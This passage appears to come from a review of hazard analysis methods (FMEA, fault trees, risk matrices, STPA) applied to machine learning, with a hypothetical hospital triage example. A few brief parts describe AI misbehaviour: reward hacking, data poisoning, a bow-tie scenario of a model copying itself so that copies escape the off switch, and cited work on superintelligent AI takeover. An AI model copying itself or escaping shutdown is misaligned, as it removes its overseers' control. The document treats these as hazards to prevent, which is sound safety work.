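In the follow-up, Varshney and Alemzadeh also noted that handing a case to a person takes time, so a system that acts within milliseconds needs something closer to a dead man's switch. For surgical robots, where nobody can list every possible outcome, they suggested learning about harms from past incidents. They drew on a study of 14 years of adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration, which Alemzadeh had written with Leveson and others. Their use of this study directly linked machine learning safety to system safety in 2016.

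Later surveys kept the four strategies but changed their meaning. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, used them to organize research on self-driving cars. They thought inherently safe AI was still far off and focused on error detectors, as a form of safe fail, and on robustness, as a form of safety margin. They described a safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and in operation, which reverses the engineering sense of the term, in which a larger margin is better.

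Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, reviewed 300 papers under three strategies. "Enhancing performance and robustness" replaced safety reserves, "run-time error detection" replaced safe fail, and procedural safeguards were reduced to a short remark about designing for users. The survey defined inherently safe models as those that are error-free, or can be verified as error-free, in their intended setting. This is closer to reliability than to safety, since the Mars lander's software did what its requirements specified and was still unsafe. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues acknowledged that safety belongs to the whole system and that they covered only the dependability of the learned component.

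*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) criticized AI safety for focusing on how likely a system is to fail rather than whether it can fail safely. The criticism is unfair to Varshney and to the work on error detectors, but it describes the drift toward robustness fairly well.

### Does interpretability remove a hazard?

Interpretability fits poorly under inherently safe design and seems closer to a procedural safeguard. Taking hydrogen out of an airship removes the danger whether or not anyone inspects the airship afterwards, but a readable model helps only if someone notices a bad rule and removes it. At IBM, the readable rules let people inspect the model, and the design became safer because people acted on what they found.

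Varshney could reply that limiting a model to a few readable rules also makes hidden quirks less likely. This is a reasonable defense of simple models, but it does not extend to explanations added to a complex model afterwards because, as Varshney and Alemzadeh themselves said, such an explanation is not the rule the model uses. The 2021 survey nevertheless listed these explanations under inherently safe design.

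Excluding non-causal features is more like removing the hydrogen, since a model can't rely on information it never receives. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical lung cancer example in which a model without causal constraints had lower error on familiar data and higher error on unfamiliar data, as Varshney would expect. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) reports experiments that replaced words with noise unless people had marked them as reasons for the label. In one result, accuracy fell by about 10% on familiar text and rose by only 1.5% on unfamiliar text, and in another it fell on both. Causal features can also be missing or badly measured. For example, blood pressure may be an excellent guide to internal bleeding, but a model can't use it if it wasn't recorded.

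Even a perfectly causal model would leave the hospital's hazard, the long wait, in place. An inherently safe emergency department might have enough staff to see everyone on arrival, without ranking a queue. That would probably cost too much, but the example shows how far the machine learning version of inherent safety has moved from the original idea.

### Hazards and organizations outside the formulas

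Varshney gave developers no procedure for finding hazards. Developers have to specify the harmful outcomes, their severity and the possible values of θ before they can use the formulas. Mining incident reports helps identify hazards, but only after incidents have happened.

He also described machine learning systems as parts of larger "sociotechnical systems", but he did not model the organization that runs them. He mentioned audits and training only as examples of procedural safeguards. Engineers' safety principles are broader, and the *Handbook of Safety Principles*, which Möller and Hansson helped edit, includes safety culture. Dobbe considers it dangerous to rely on a model alone to contain every safety constraint. Dobbe and Raji advise people to expect models to fail and to examine the measures that take over when they do.

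Suppose the hospital installs model B with a reject option and then cuts a nurse from the night shift. Patients whom the model declines to rank now wait longer to be seen. The model's measured risk and safety factor have not changed, but the hazard has become more likely.

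## Failure modes and hazard tables for AI models, 2019–2023

Varshney's formulas help only developers who already know which harms to worry about. Engineers have older procedures for finding harms and deciding which to deal with first, and writers on AI safety took up several of them between 2019 and 2023. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with the parts of a system and work out what harm they could do. In fault tree analysis, they start with a harm and work out its possible causes. A risk matrix ranks dangers that analysts have already found.

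### Scores, trees and matrices

In an FMEA, analysts list everything a system has to do and ask how each function could go wrong. Each answer is a failure mode, and for each one they write down its effect, its cause and the controls that might reveal it. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the method, the analysts then score severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

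RPN = S × O × D

The failure modes with the highest numbers come first for repair, so a detection score of 10 has to mean that a failure is very hard to notice. Rismani and colleagues, who were introducing FMEA to machine learning practitioners, print the scale in reverse, which would give well-hidden failures the lowest numbers.

An FMEA of the hospital's triage system might include these two rows, with invented scores:

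| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads blank fields as normal | A patient with internal bleeding waits too long and suffers lasting harm | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Model ranks minor injuries slightly too high | Other patients wait a little longer, in discomfort | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |

Ranking by RPN gives the first problem no priority over the second, although the first is far more serious. A failure that kills patients, with scores of 10, 2 and 8, would have an RPN of 160 and rank below both. Multiplying the scores can therefore place a frequent minor problem above a rare disaster. It also treats the scores as measurements when they are only ranks, since a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products. The hospital could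 avoid the worst results by first dealing with every failure mode whose severity is 8 or more, whatever its RPN.

Also, an FMEA probably would not have produced the first row because, as Rismani and colleagues point out, the method relies on its users to imagine how components interact. Someone on the team would have had to ask what the model does when a record arrives late.

In a fault tree, analysts put an undesired event at the top and work back through its causes, joining them with AND and OR. For example, in a hospital where a model ranks patients by urgency, a patient with internal bleeding waits too long if the model ranks him too low AND the nurse does not override the ranking. Suppose the model ranks 2% of such patients too low and the nurse misses a tenth of these mistakes. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. But if missing records both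 cause the model's mistakes and hide them from the nurse, so that she misses nine in ten, the probability is 0.018, nine times as high. An analyst can add a shared cause like this to the tree only if they know about it.

A risk matrix is a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. Each cell lists a response for managers, such as stopping work or accepting the risk.

### Microsoft's catalogue of failures

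In February 2019, *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability, stated that machine learning "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures". It proposed drawing on reliability engineering, a natural choice, though that field does little about systems that cause harm while working as specified.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, published in November 2019 by Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, lists 17 failures. Eleven are attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data. In one example, researchers corrupted 8% of a dataset used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The other six failures are unintended, and Amodei and colleagues had described three of them (reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift) in 2016.

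Kumar and colleagues defined an unintentional failure as one in which a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The Mars lander's problem fits this definition, although Leveson would not call it a failure.

The catalogue amounts to the first column of an FMEA. It has no scores, and it doesn't trace any failure to a loss in a particular system. Its "Compromises" column lists "Safety of the system" for all six unintended failures. But the catalogue had practical results. According to Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft changed its development process so that all its engineers who build machine learning systems have a threat model, a guide to finding possible attacks before release. A companion document, the "bug bar", rates the severity of each kind of vulnerability.

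### FMEA inside an audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, adopted failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) by name in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They knew of no earlier use of the method on the ethical risks of production AI systems. They proposed that a company's own staff audit a product before launch in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

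Auditors begin the FMEA during mapping, when they find out who built the product and how. During testing, they use it to decide what to test, and try specially chosen inputs to trigger the failures it lists. They add the results to the FMEA and rate each risk high, mid or low by combining its severity with its likelihood. Finally, they agree with the engineers on what to fix.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit with a fictional consultancy and its two clients. One client wants a model to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The other client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The booths would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The audit might lead the consultancy to cancel the child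 abuse project, retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, and make the automatic shutter optional.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" (Raji et al., 2020) explains well where failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) could fit into AI development, and it includes a worked set of audit documents for a hypothetical photo booth. It does not apply FMEA to a real system.

The likelihood estimates in these hazard tables are also weak. They come from failure rates in adversarial testing, where testers choose inputs because they might cause failures. If a hospital's triage model fails on 30 out of 100 difficult records, the hospital learns that the problem exists, but not how many of its patients have records like that.

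### A hazard table for Codex

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) analyzed Codex, an OpenAI language model that was trained further on public code and wrote programs from instructions in ordinary English. The analysis took place at OpenAI and covered the service through which outside users would send requests to the model.

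Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before they looked for hazards. They chose this order, which they acknowledged may seem backwards, because a traditional risk assessment assumes some knowledge of a system's abilities and limits, and nobody yet had that knowledge for models of this kind. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It did not write correct code for processes that run at the same time and have to coordinate, and it could not turn a high-level description of a whole system, such as an aircraft, into software.

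They then defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgment that damage people's lives. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating would not count. To rank the hazards, they used a matrix with likelihood levels from a US military safety standard and their own severity categories. It assigns these responses:

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
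|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Critical (2) | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Major (3) | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| Minor (4) | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

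The published analysis includes three sample hazards. Khlaaf and colleagues rated biased code 2B, which means operations must stop. Controls such as blocking some outputs and documenting the model's limits lowered the rating to 2C, which would require senior managers to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A second hazard, in which a programmer's code contains a bug and Codex adds more bugs, received the same ratings.

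The third hazard was that hostile groups might use Codex to help build weapons or other safety-critical systems. It was first rated 1E, because Codex was not capable enough, and the controls lowered it to 3E. The change in severity is odd, because the controls limited how many requests users could make and how complex the resulting code could be. Such limits might make a weapon harder to build but would not make it less deadly, so one would expect them to change the likelihood instead. The two ratings also call for the same response. Khlaaf and colleagues admitted that it was still an open question how much each control reduces the risk.

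Leveson would probably call buggy code a cause and reserve "hazard" for something like insecure software in use at a bank. But the Codex table links each behavior of the model to its triggers, its effects, the controls, and a way of checking that the controls work. Microsoft's catalogue has none of these links for its unintended failures. The Codex analysis does apply safety engineering, though the published version is a simplified sample.

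### Ten techniques from more than a hundred

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for risk assessment methods that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could borrow. These companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In an earlier 2023 survey of 51 experts by Schuett and others, 98% agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model.

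Koessler and Schuett started from an international standard, IEC 31010, and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 and selected ten, which they recommended with different degrees of enthusiasm:

- They strongly recommended risk taxonomies, risk matrices, and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts.
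- They recommended scenario analysis, maps of causes and consequences, "fishbone" diagrams that trace a risk back to its sources, and bow tie analysis.
- They encouraged checklists, cross-impact analysis (which asks experts how one event would change the likelihood of others), and STPA, the hazard analysis method built on Leveson's accident model.

A bow tie diagram has an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with controls in between. In one example, the event is a model copying itself during training. A possible cause is that the model has access to extra hardware, and a preventive control is to keep the model physically cut off from other networks. A possible consequence is that copies escape the off switch, and a reactive control is software that searches for copies.

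Koessler and Schuett left FMEA and fault trees off the list because they regarded both as techniques for hardware reliability, and probably too simple for catastrophes that involve many interacting technical, economic and political factors. They made the same criticism of Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's 2017 suggestion to use fault trees to study how a superintelligent AI might take over.

This reasoning counts against some of their own choices. They acknowledged that a bow tie combines a fault tree with an event tree (which runs forward from an event to its consequences), that a fishbone diagram is arguably a special type of fault tree, and that both assume simple chains of causes. However, bow ties draw attention to controls, fishbone diagrams prompt people to consider several categories of cause, and both are quick to learn. STPA handles interactions much better, but they gave it only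 their weakest recommendation because it takes a long time to learn and use. They advised companies to start with bow ties and use STPA for complex issues.

Koessler and Schuett explained the techniques well and suggested uses for each, but did not carry out an assessment. They wrote that the techniques would be obvious to risk managers in other industries.

### Catalogues and hazard analysis

Microsoft's catalogue lists failure modes without connecting them to losses, so a safety engineer could fairly object that it is not a hazard analysis. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) makes a related point from computer security, where practitioners usually keep one list of general kinds of weakness and another of specific flaws in specific products. It places Microsoft's entries on the first list. The hospital's managers could read that models suffer from distributional shift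 and still not realize that their ambulance patients arrive before their records do.

A catalogue can also mislead readers about which kinds of failure are most likely. Eleven of the 17 failures in Microsoft's catalogue are attacks, and Kumar and colleagues began their work because researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks in two years. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed 92 incidents from a public database and found malicious intent in only eight. The database may not be representative, and it would not include a model theft that nobody noticed. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the catalogue's proportions reflect what researchers chose to study.

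Kumar and colleagues partly answered this objection. They called the catalogue a "living document" and did not prescribe defenses, because these depend on the scenario. Instead, they referred engineers to the threat model for the next step, which makes the catalogue an input to an analysis. Raji and colleagues went further by combining FMEA with a social impact assessment, interviews with developers, and "what if" questions about the wider system. They also cited Leveson's warning that designers and users may have very different ideas of how a system behaves. An audit that followed all of this advice would answer the objection, but FMEA would be only one part of that audit.

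Authors have continued to produce lists of failure modes. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats four of Microsoft's six unintended failures, and *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts 15 failures of applications built on language models into three groups. Unlike a hazard analysis, which has to be redone for each system, a list is useful to everyone who builds such systems.

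### Likelihood without a track record

Both the RPN and the risk matrix require an estimate of likelihood. Analysts usually get one from a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which they can count how often something went wrong. The hospital has a reference class because it can count how many ambulance patients arrived before their records last year. A general-purpose model may not have one, because people may use it for tasks that nobody has tried before and the developer may replace it within months. Koessler and Schuett add that AI catastrophes have never happened and most likely won't happen twice.

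Khlaaf and colleagues agreed that numbers were not always available for Codex, so they used verbal levels such as "remote" and relied on their tests of its abilities. This works well for tasks a model can't do. Codex could not design an aerospace system, for example, so "improbable" was a reasonable rating. The method is less reliable for tasks the model can do, because the tests don't measure how often people will request those tasks. A rating based on what a model can't do also goes out of date when the model improves, which is why Khlaaf and colleagues called for continuous evaluation.

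Koessler and Schuett preferred qualitative methods but thought companies should at least try to quantify risks, if only to make their concerns easier to compare. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggested rating vulnerability instead, as high, medium or low depending on how good the company's controls are. A company can assess its controls without predicting how often they will be needed, but it can also overrate a control, such as a nurse's power to override a model's ranking.

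Koessler and Schuett also warned that ratings depend on how finely analysts divide up the risks. Someone could split the biased code hazard, rated 2B, into several narrower ones by programming language or type of user. Each might be rare enough for a 2C, and then no single row would require OpenAI to stop, although the total harm would be the same. They advised companies to keep the level of detail as consistent as possible. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a more definite rule, which treats two incidents as different failure modes if preventing one would leave the other uncaught.

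Another response is to assess one use at a time. Raji and colleagues noted that makers of medical devices must state an intended use, and that the same algorithm could have very different risks when identifying cats than when identifying tumors. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational envelope, and within a narrow envelope there may be enough past cases to count.

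Khlaaf moved in this direction after she left OpenAI for Trail of Bits, a security company, where she wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). The company announced in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) that it would assess the "bespoke" risks of individual AI systems. It argued in *ToB NTIA Comments*, a submission to a US government agency's inquiry into AI accountability, that without legal standards such practices are meaningful only to the extent that they test claims developers have already specified.

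Hazard analysis is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who sells it partly for uses that nobody has listed. The developer could specify an operating envelope for hospital triage and analyze the hazards within it, but would need to know how patients and records reach the emergency department. The hospital knows that but does not know how the developer trained the model, so neither could complete the analysis alone.

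## STAMP and STPA: accidents as inadequate control of a whole system

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is the accident model Nancy Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World*. It suits a hazard analysis split between a vendor and a hospital because it treats everyone who can influence a hazard, from the nurse to the regulator, as part of one system. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a step-by-step method, based on STAMP, for working out in advance how losses could happen. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) presents her work as an extension of System Safety, a practice that aerospace and defense engineers, mainly in the United States, have used for about 70 years.

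### Why safety is not the sum of the parts

Engineers often analyze a complicated machine by examining its parts separately and combining the results. This works for an aircraft's weight, and engineers calculate reliability in a similar way, from figures for each component. According to Leveson and Thomas, the approach assumes that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, that there are no feedback loops, and that engineers can study interactions two parts at a time.

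Safety often violates these assumptions because it depends on how the parts interact. Systems theorists call such a property "emergent". In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington State installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as intended, so testing it in a garage would have revealed no fault.

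If interactions can cause accidents, then preventing accidents requires limits on interactions as well as better parts. Leveson calls these limits safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. Airlines might all schedule landings at Heathrow for 5 p.m., so air traffic controllers have to enforce the distance, even if some flights arrive late. In STAMP, accidents happen when the system does not enforce its constraints adequately. A broken part is one possible reason, so STAMP extends older accident models rather than replacing them. Its definition of "control" is broad enough to include relief valves, maintenance schedules, laws and insurance policies, which can all help to enforce a constraint.

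### Controllers and process models

A controller is a person, organization or device that acts on a process to keep it within its constraints. It sends control actions, receives feedback about their effects, and chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. A driver's process model might include the belief that the car is in park, while a program's might consist of a few stored variables. In a passage that Dobbe quotes, Leveson says that accidents often occur when the process model does not match the process.

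This happened to two controllers at once when a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's software blocked them until switches registered weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches did not activate and the software treated the aircraft as still airborne. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas present this crash, like the Mars lander's, as one in which no component failed.

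Dobbe lists four conditions that a controller has to meet. The nurse in the hypothetical hospital meets only some of them:

- **Goal:** The controller must have objectives and safety constraints to enforce. The nurse has to get urgent patients seen in time.
- **Action:** The controller must be able to affect the process. She can move a patient up the queue.
- **Observability:** The controller must be able to find out what state the process is in. Her screen does not show which fields in a record were blank, so she can do this only in part.
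- **Model:** The controller must have a model of the process. Dobbe adds that a human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. Nobody has told the nurse that the software reads a blank field as a normal result.

If the hospital's managers promise that "a nurse can always override the model", they have guaranteed only the action condition.

### From the operator to the regulator

Most systems have many controllers, and STAMP arranges them in a hierarchy called the safety control structure. Operators control the machinery, managers control the operators' work through training and instructions, and regulators control the company through rules and inspections. Each level sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it.

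Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses this structure to explain a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst pellets in a reactor. They were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people. Leveson notes that the protective equipment had worked as designed.

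The operators had raised the heat when it was already too high because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They ignored alarms because they considered them normal during a restart. Their managers relied on them to notice anything strange, but had not trained them for restarts. Government inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right documents.

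Everyone at the plant also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The hospital runs the same risk with each month's new version of the triage model.

Leveson's analysis is more useful than one that stops at "operator error", because it identifies things that Shell and the inspectors could change. However, she defines control so broadly that it is hard to imagine an accident that would not count as inadequate control. STAMP is therefore better judged as a guide to where investigators should look than as a theory that accidents could confirm or refute.

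### Applying STPA to the hospital

The handbook divides STPA into four steps. Analysts define losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which those actions could occur. They write constraints along the way.

**Losses and hazards.** As before, the hospital's loss is harm to a waiting patient, and the hazard is too long a wait for a patient in urgent need. Analysts reverse the hazard to get a constraint on the whole system, which is that patients in urgent need must be seen within a safe time. They then add a second constraint that if such a patient has waited too long, the staff must find out and treat the patient immediately. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution, such as an alarm, at this stage because the analysts might overlook a better one.

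**Control structure.** A simple version for the hospital has five controllers:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approve the model or withdraw it from use | Incident reports |
| Vendor | Release a new version each month | Patient records |
| Hospital managers | Set staffing and instructions; accept or suspend the model | Waiting times, complaints |
| Nurse | Override the ranking; send a patient to a doctor | The screen; the patients she can see |
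| Triage model | Rank patients | Fields in each patient's record |

The table already shows a gap, because the managers can suspend the model but receive no feedback about what changes between versions.

Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure "does not assume obedience". It shows that the nurse has the formal authority and the means to override the model's ranking, but not that she will use them. If she always accepts the ranking, the model controls the queue in practice and she only implements its ranking.

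**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the handbook illustrates with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The system might not brake on landing, might brake during takeoff, might brake too late after touchdown, or might stop braking before the aircraft has slowed enough. The hospital has at least one example of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action (UCA) |
|---|---|
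| Not given | UCA-1: The nurse does not override the ranking when it places a patient in urgent need low in the queue. |
| Given when unsafe | UCA-2: The vendor releases a retrained version when it ranks some urgent patients lower than the previous version did. |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: The model ranks an ambulance patient before the patient's record has arrived. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: The managers end extra nursing cover while patients in urgent need are still waiting. |

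Each entry must describe the real situation, not the controller's beliefs about it. UCA-1 therefore leaves out the nurse's deference to the model, which is a possible cause, and analysts deal with causes in the next step.

The analysts now write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The nurse might fail to override a low ranking because every low ranking she checked last month was correct, so she has stopped checking on busy nights, and nothing on the screen prompts her to start again.

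Retraining can make this worse. Suppose the March version ranks patients with chest pain near the top unless they clearly have something harmless, such as a strained muscle. Doctors see these patients quickly, and most of them do well. The vendor measures urgency by whether patients got worse, so the new records make chest pain look less dangerous, and the April version ranks it lower. It is more accurate than the March version on these records and exceeds the accuracy the contract requires, so the vendor releases it on schedule. The nurse has learned from the March version that a low ranking for chest pain means a strained muscle, so she sees no reason to override the model, and a man having a heart attack stays eighth in the queue.

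The man may die even though the model, the vendor and the nurse all met their specifications. The nurse's rule of thumb was reasonable in March but dangerous in April, although the rule itself had not changed. Leveson and Thomas list this as a distinct cause of unsafe control, in which a way of making decisions becomes inadequate because something else has changed.

Analysts also look for safe actions that have no effect. For example, the nurse might move a patient to the top of the queue, but the software might move the patient back down when another record arrives and it recalculates the ranking.

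**Constraints.** Analysts get a first version of each constraint by reversing an unsafe control action. The result can be useless by itself, since an instruction to override every wrong ranking only tells the nurse to be right. The scenarios show what else would have to change:

1. The nurse must override the ranking when it places a patient in urgent need low in the queue. To make this possible, the screen must mark blank fields, and the nurse must enter her own estimate of urgency before she sees the model's.
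2. The vendor must not release a version that ranks any group of urgent patients lower than the previous version did. Each month the vendor must run both versions on the same past patients, and emergency doctors must review every group that has moved down. Checking the rankings against what happened to the patients would not be enough, because patients with chest pain did well partly because they were seen quickly.
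3. The model must not rank a patient whose record has not arrived. The nurse must assess that patient herself.
4. The managers must not end extra nursing cover while patients in urgent need are still waiting.

Testing only the model's accuracy would not have produced any of these constraints. An experienced emergency nurse might have suggested several without STPA, but the method gives the hospital a reason to examine the vendor's release schedule and the managers' staffing decisions as well as the screen.

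### The dispute over probability

The second constraint leads to a difficult decision. Suppose the May version would catch ten more heart attacks a year than the April version but miss one more stroke. Under STPA, releasing the May version is an unsafe control action because one group of urgent patients would wait longer. STPA does not determine whether the hospital should accept the new version, and patients might be worse off if the hospital refused. To decide, the managers would need to know roughly how often each kind of case occurs, and STPA does not calculate probabilities.

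Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random. They also cite a badly wrong estimate by a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries, which calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Their other argument is that STPA is a worst-case method. An engineer designing automatic brakes wants to stop them from engaging during takeoff, even if the pilots would probably react in time. For the same reason, analysts must not omit an unsafe action just because a safeguard already exists. If the hospital's analysts had assumed that the nurse would catch the model's mistakes, they might not have asked what her screen shows.

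In STAMP, Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This directs attention to things an organization can improve. But managers who can afford only one of two controls will want to know which would prevent more harm, which depends on how often each would be needed and how often it would work. The handbook allows analysts to rank their findings by the losses they could lead to, but this would give a death that might happen once in a century the same priority as one that might happen next week.

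Software is not random, but some frequencies can still be measured when it is in use. The triage model always gives the same ranking for the same record, but the hospital can count how often records arrive late and how often nurses override the model. These figures would be less useful for predicting next month's version, and they don't cover scenarios that nobody has thought of. Calculated probabilities are most misleading when analysts treat them as covering those scenarios too. A sensible approach would be to use STPA to find the ways a system can cause harm, then estimate frequencies where there is something to count. Leveson's lesson, as Dobbe reports it, is that risk "may be best understood" in ways other than probabilistic analysis, which does not rule out estimating some frequencies.

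### Labor and the analyst's diagram

STPA also has a reputation for being hard work. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of Leveson's 2004 paper of that name, calls STAMP demanding because the analyst has to model an entire sociotechnical control structure. The hospital example produces a long list of questions with only five controllers, and a real emergency department has many more controllers.

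Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can start with a simple diagram of one controller, one control action and one controlled process, then add detail where it matters. A flight crew of three pilots, for example, can be a single box at first. Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA has turned out to be much cheaper than traditional methods. Some of the savings probably come from starting early, since analysts can use STPA before engineers have a detailed design, when changes cost little.

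A more serious worry is that the results depend on the control structure the analyst draws. According to the handbook, mistakes about who controls whom usually do little damage. For example, an analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it when identifying unsafe control actions, but should find the same problem when considering missing or delayed feedback in the loss scenarios step.

This addresses mislabeled arrows but not missing boxes. If the hospital's analysts forgot to include the vendor, the later steps might not lead them to the monthly retraining. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe use of a listed control action belongs to one of the types. The analyst may still have left some control actions off the list. They also acknowledge that control structures usually leave out physical relationships,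 such as how close components are. The hospital's diagram would not show that a pillar hides half the waiting room from the nurse's desk.

Analysts can revise the diagram as they learn more, which helps if somebody notices the omission. Leveson does not claim that any method finds everything, and she writes in *Safety III* that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, and it also means that analysts have to choose between STPA and other methods by how well each performs in practice.

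### Comparisons with older methods

The 2018 handbook claims that in all of the many comparisons with traditional methods, STPA found every causal scenario the other methods found, and many more.

Independent evidence is less favorable to STPA. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Only 13 of the 30 distinct hazards appeared in both lists, so each method missed some that the other found. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results, but the low overlap suggests that engineers should use both when they can.

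The study has limits as a test of STPA. One author carried out the STPA analysis, and many of the "hazards" were problems such as a missing signal between two components, which Leveson would call causes. The analysis also rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes should still prevent a crash, but the handbook's worst-case approach is meant to avoid relying on safeguards in this way. Counting hazards also gives each one the same weight, although one overlooked hazard may matter more than ten others.

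*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* evaluated STPA against Functional Hazard Analysis, another method often recommended for systems with a lot of software, and judged STPA the better choice.

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison in the process industry. Its authors apparently include John Thomas, co-author of the handbook. The study used a fertilizer plant to compare STPA with HAZOP, in which a team searches a design for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. An expert team's HAZOP had recommended 436 actions before the plant opened. A hydrogen fire later occurred, partly because the design did not require a gas valve to close when another unit shut down. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analyzed the same design and identified the missing requirement. This team was less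 than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

This is impressive, and it supports Leveson's reply about cost. But the test used an incident that the HAZOP team had already missed, so it could not reveal accidents that HAZOP would have prevented and STPA would not. A fairer test would use several plants, chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong at them.

Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist. She says many of the published ones set experienced HAZOP teams against beginners in STPA, or use very simple systems. If so, some of the disappointing results reflect the analysts rather than the method. But a hospital considering STPA for the first time would also rely on beginners. Leveson calls for more research on how well analysts perform the method after training and what it costs.

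## Early uses of STPA on machine learning systems

Engineers of automated vehicles were among the first to try STPA on the kinds of system that now depend on machine learning. They usually drew the part that might be learned as a single box in the control structure and asked what would happen if its output was wrong. This helped them decide what to build around a model, but it showed little about how the training data or process might cause the wrong output. Later researchers disagreed about whether analysts need to analyze what is inside the box.

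### A car and an autopilot

In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues analyzed a fully automated car that the German company Continental was developing. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise from malfunctions. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues also wanted to find hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions. They identified 24 possible accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios that could lead to those actions.

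Some of the published hazards, such as the car "receives wrong environmental model data", are only causes of hazards in Leveson's terms. The matching constraint is that the car must receive correct data at all times while driving. Engineers can define correct data for a wheel speed sensor, but this is much harder for a model that finds pedestrians in camera images, because developers train such models on examples when they can't write down the rule.

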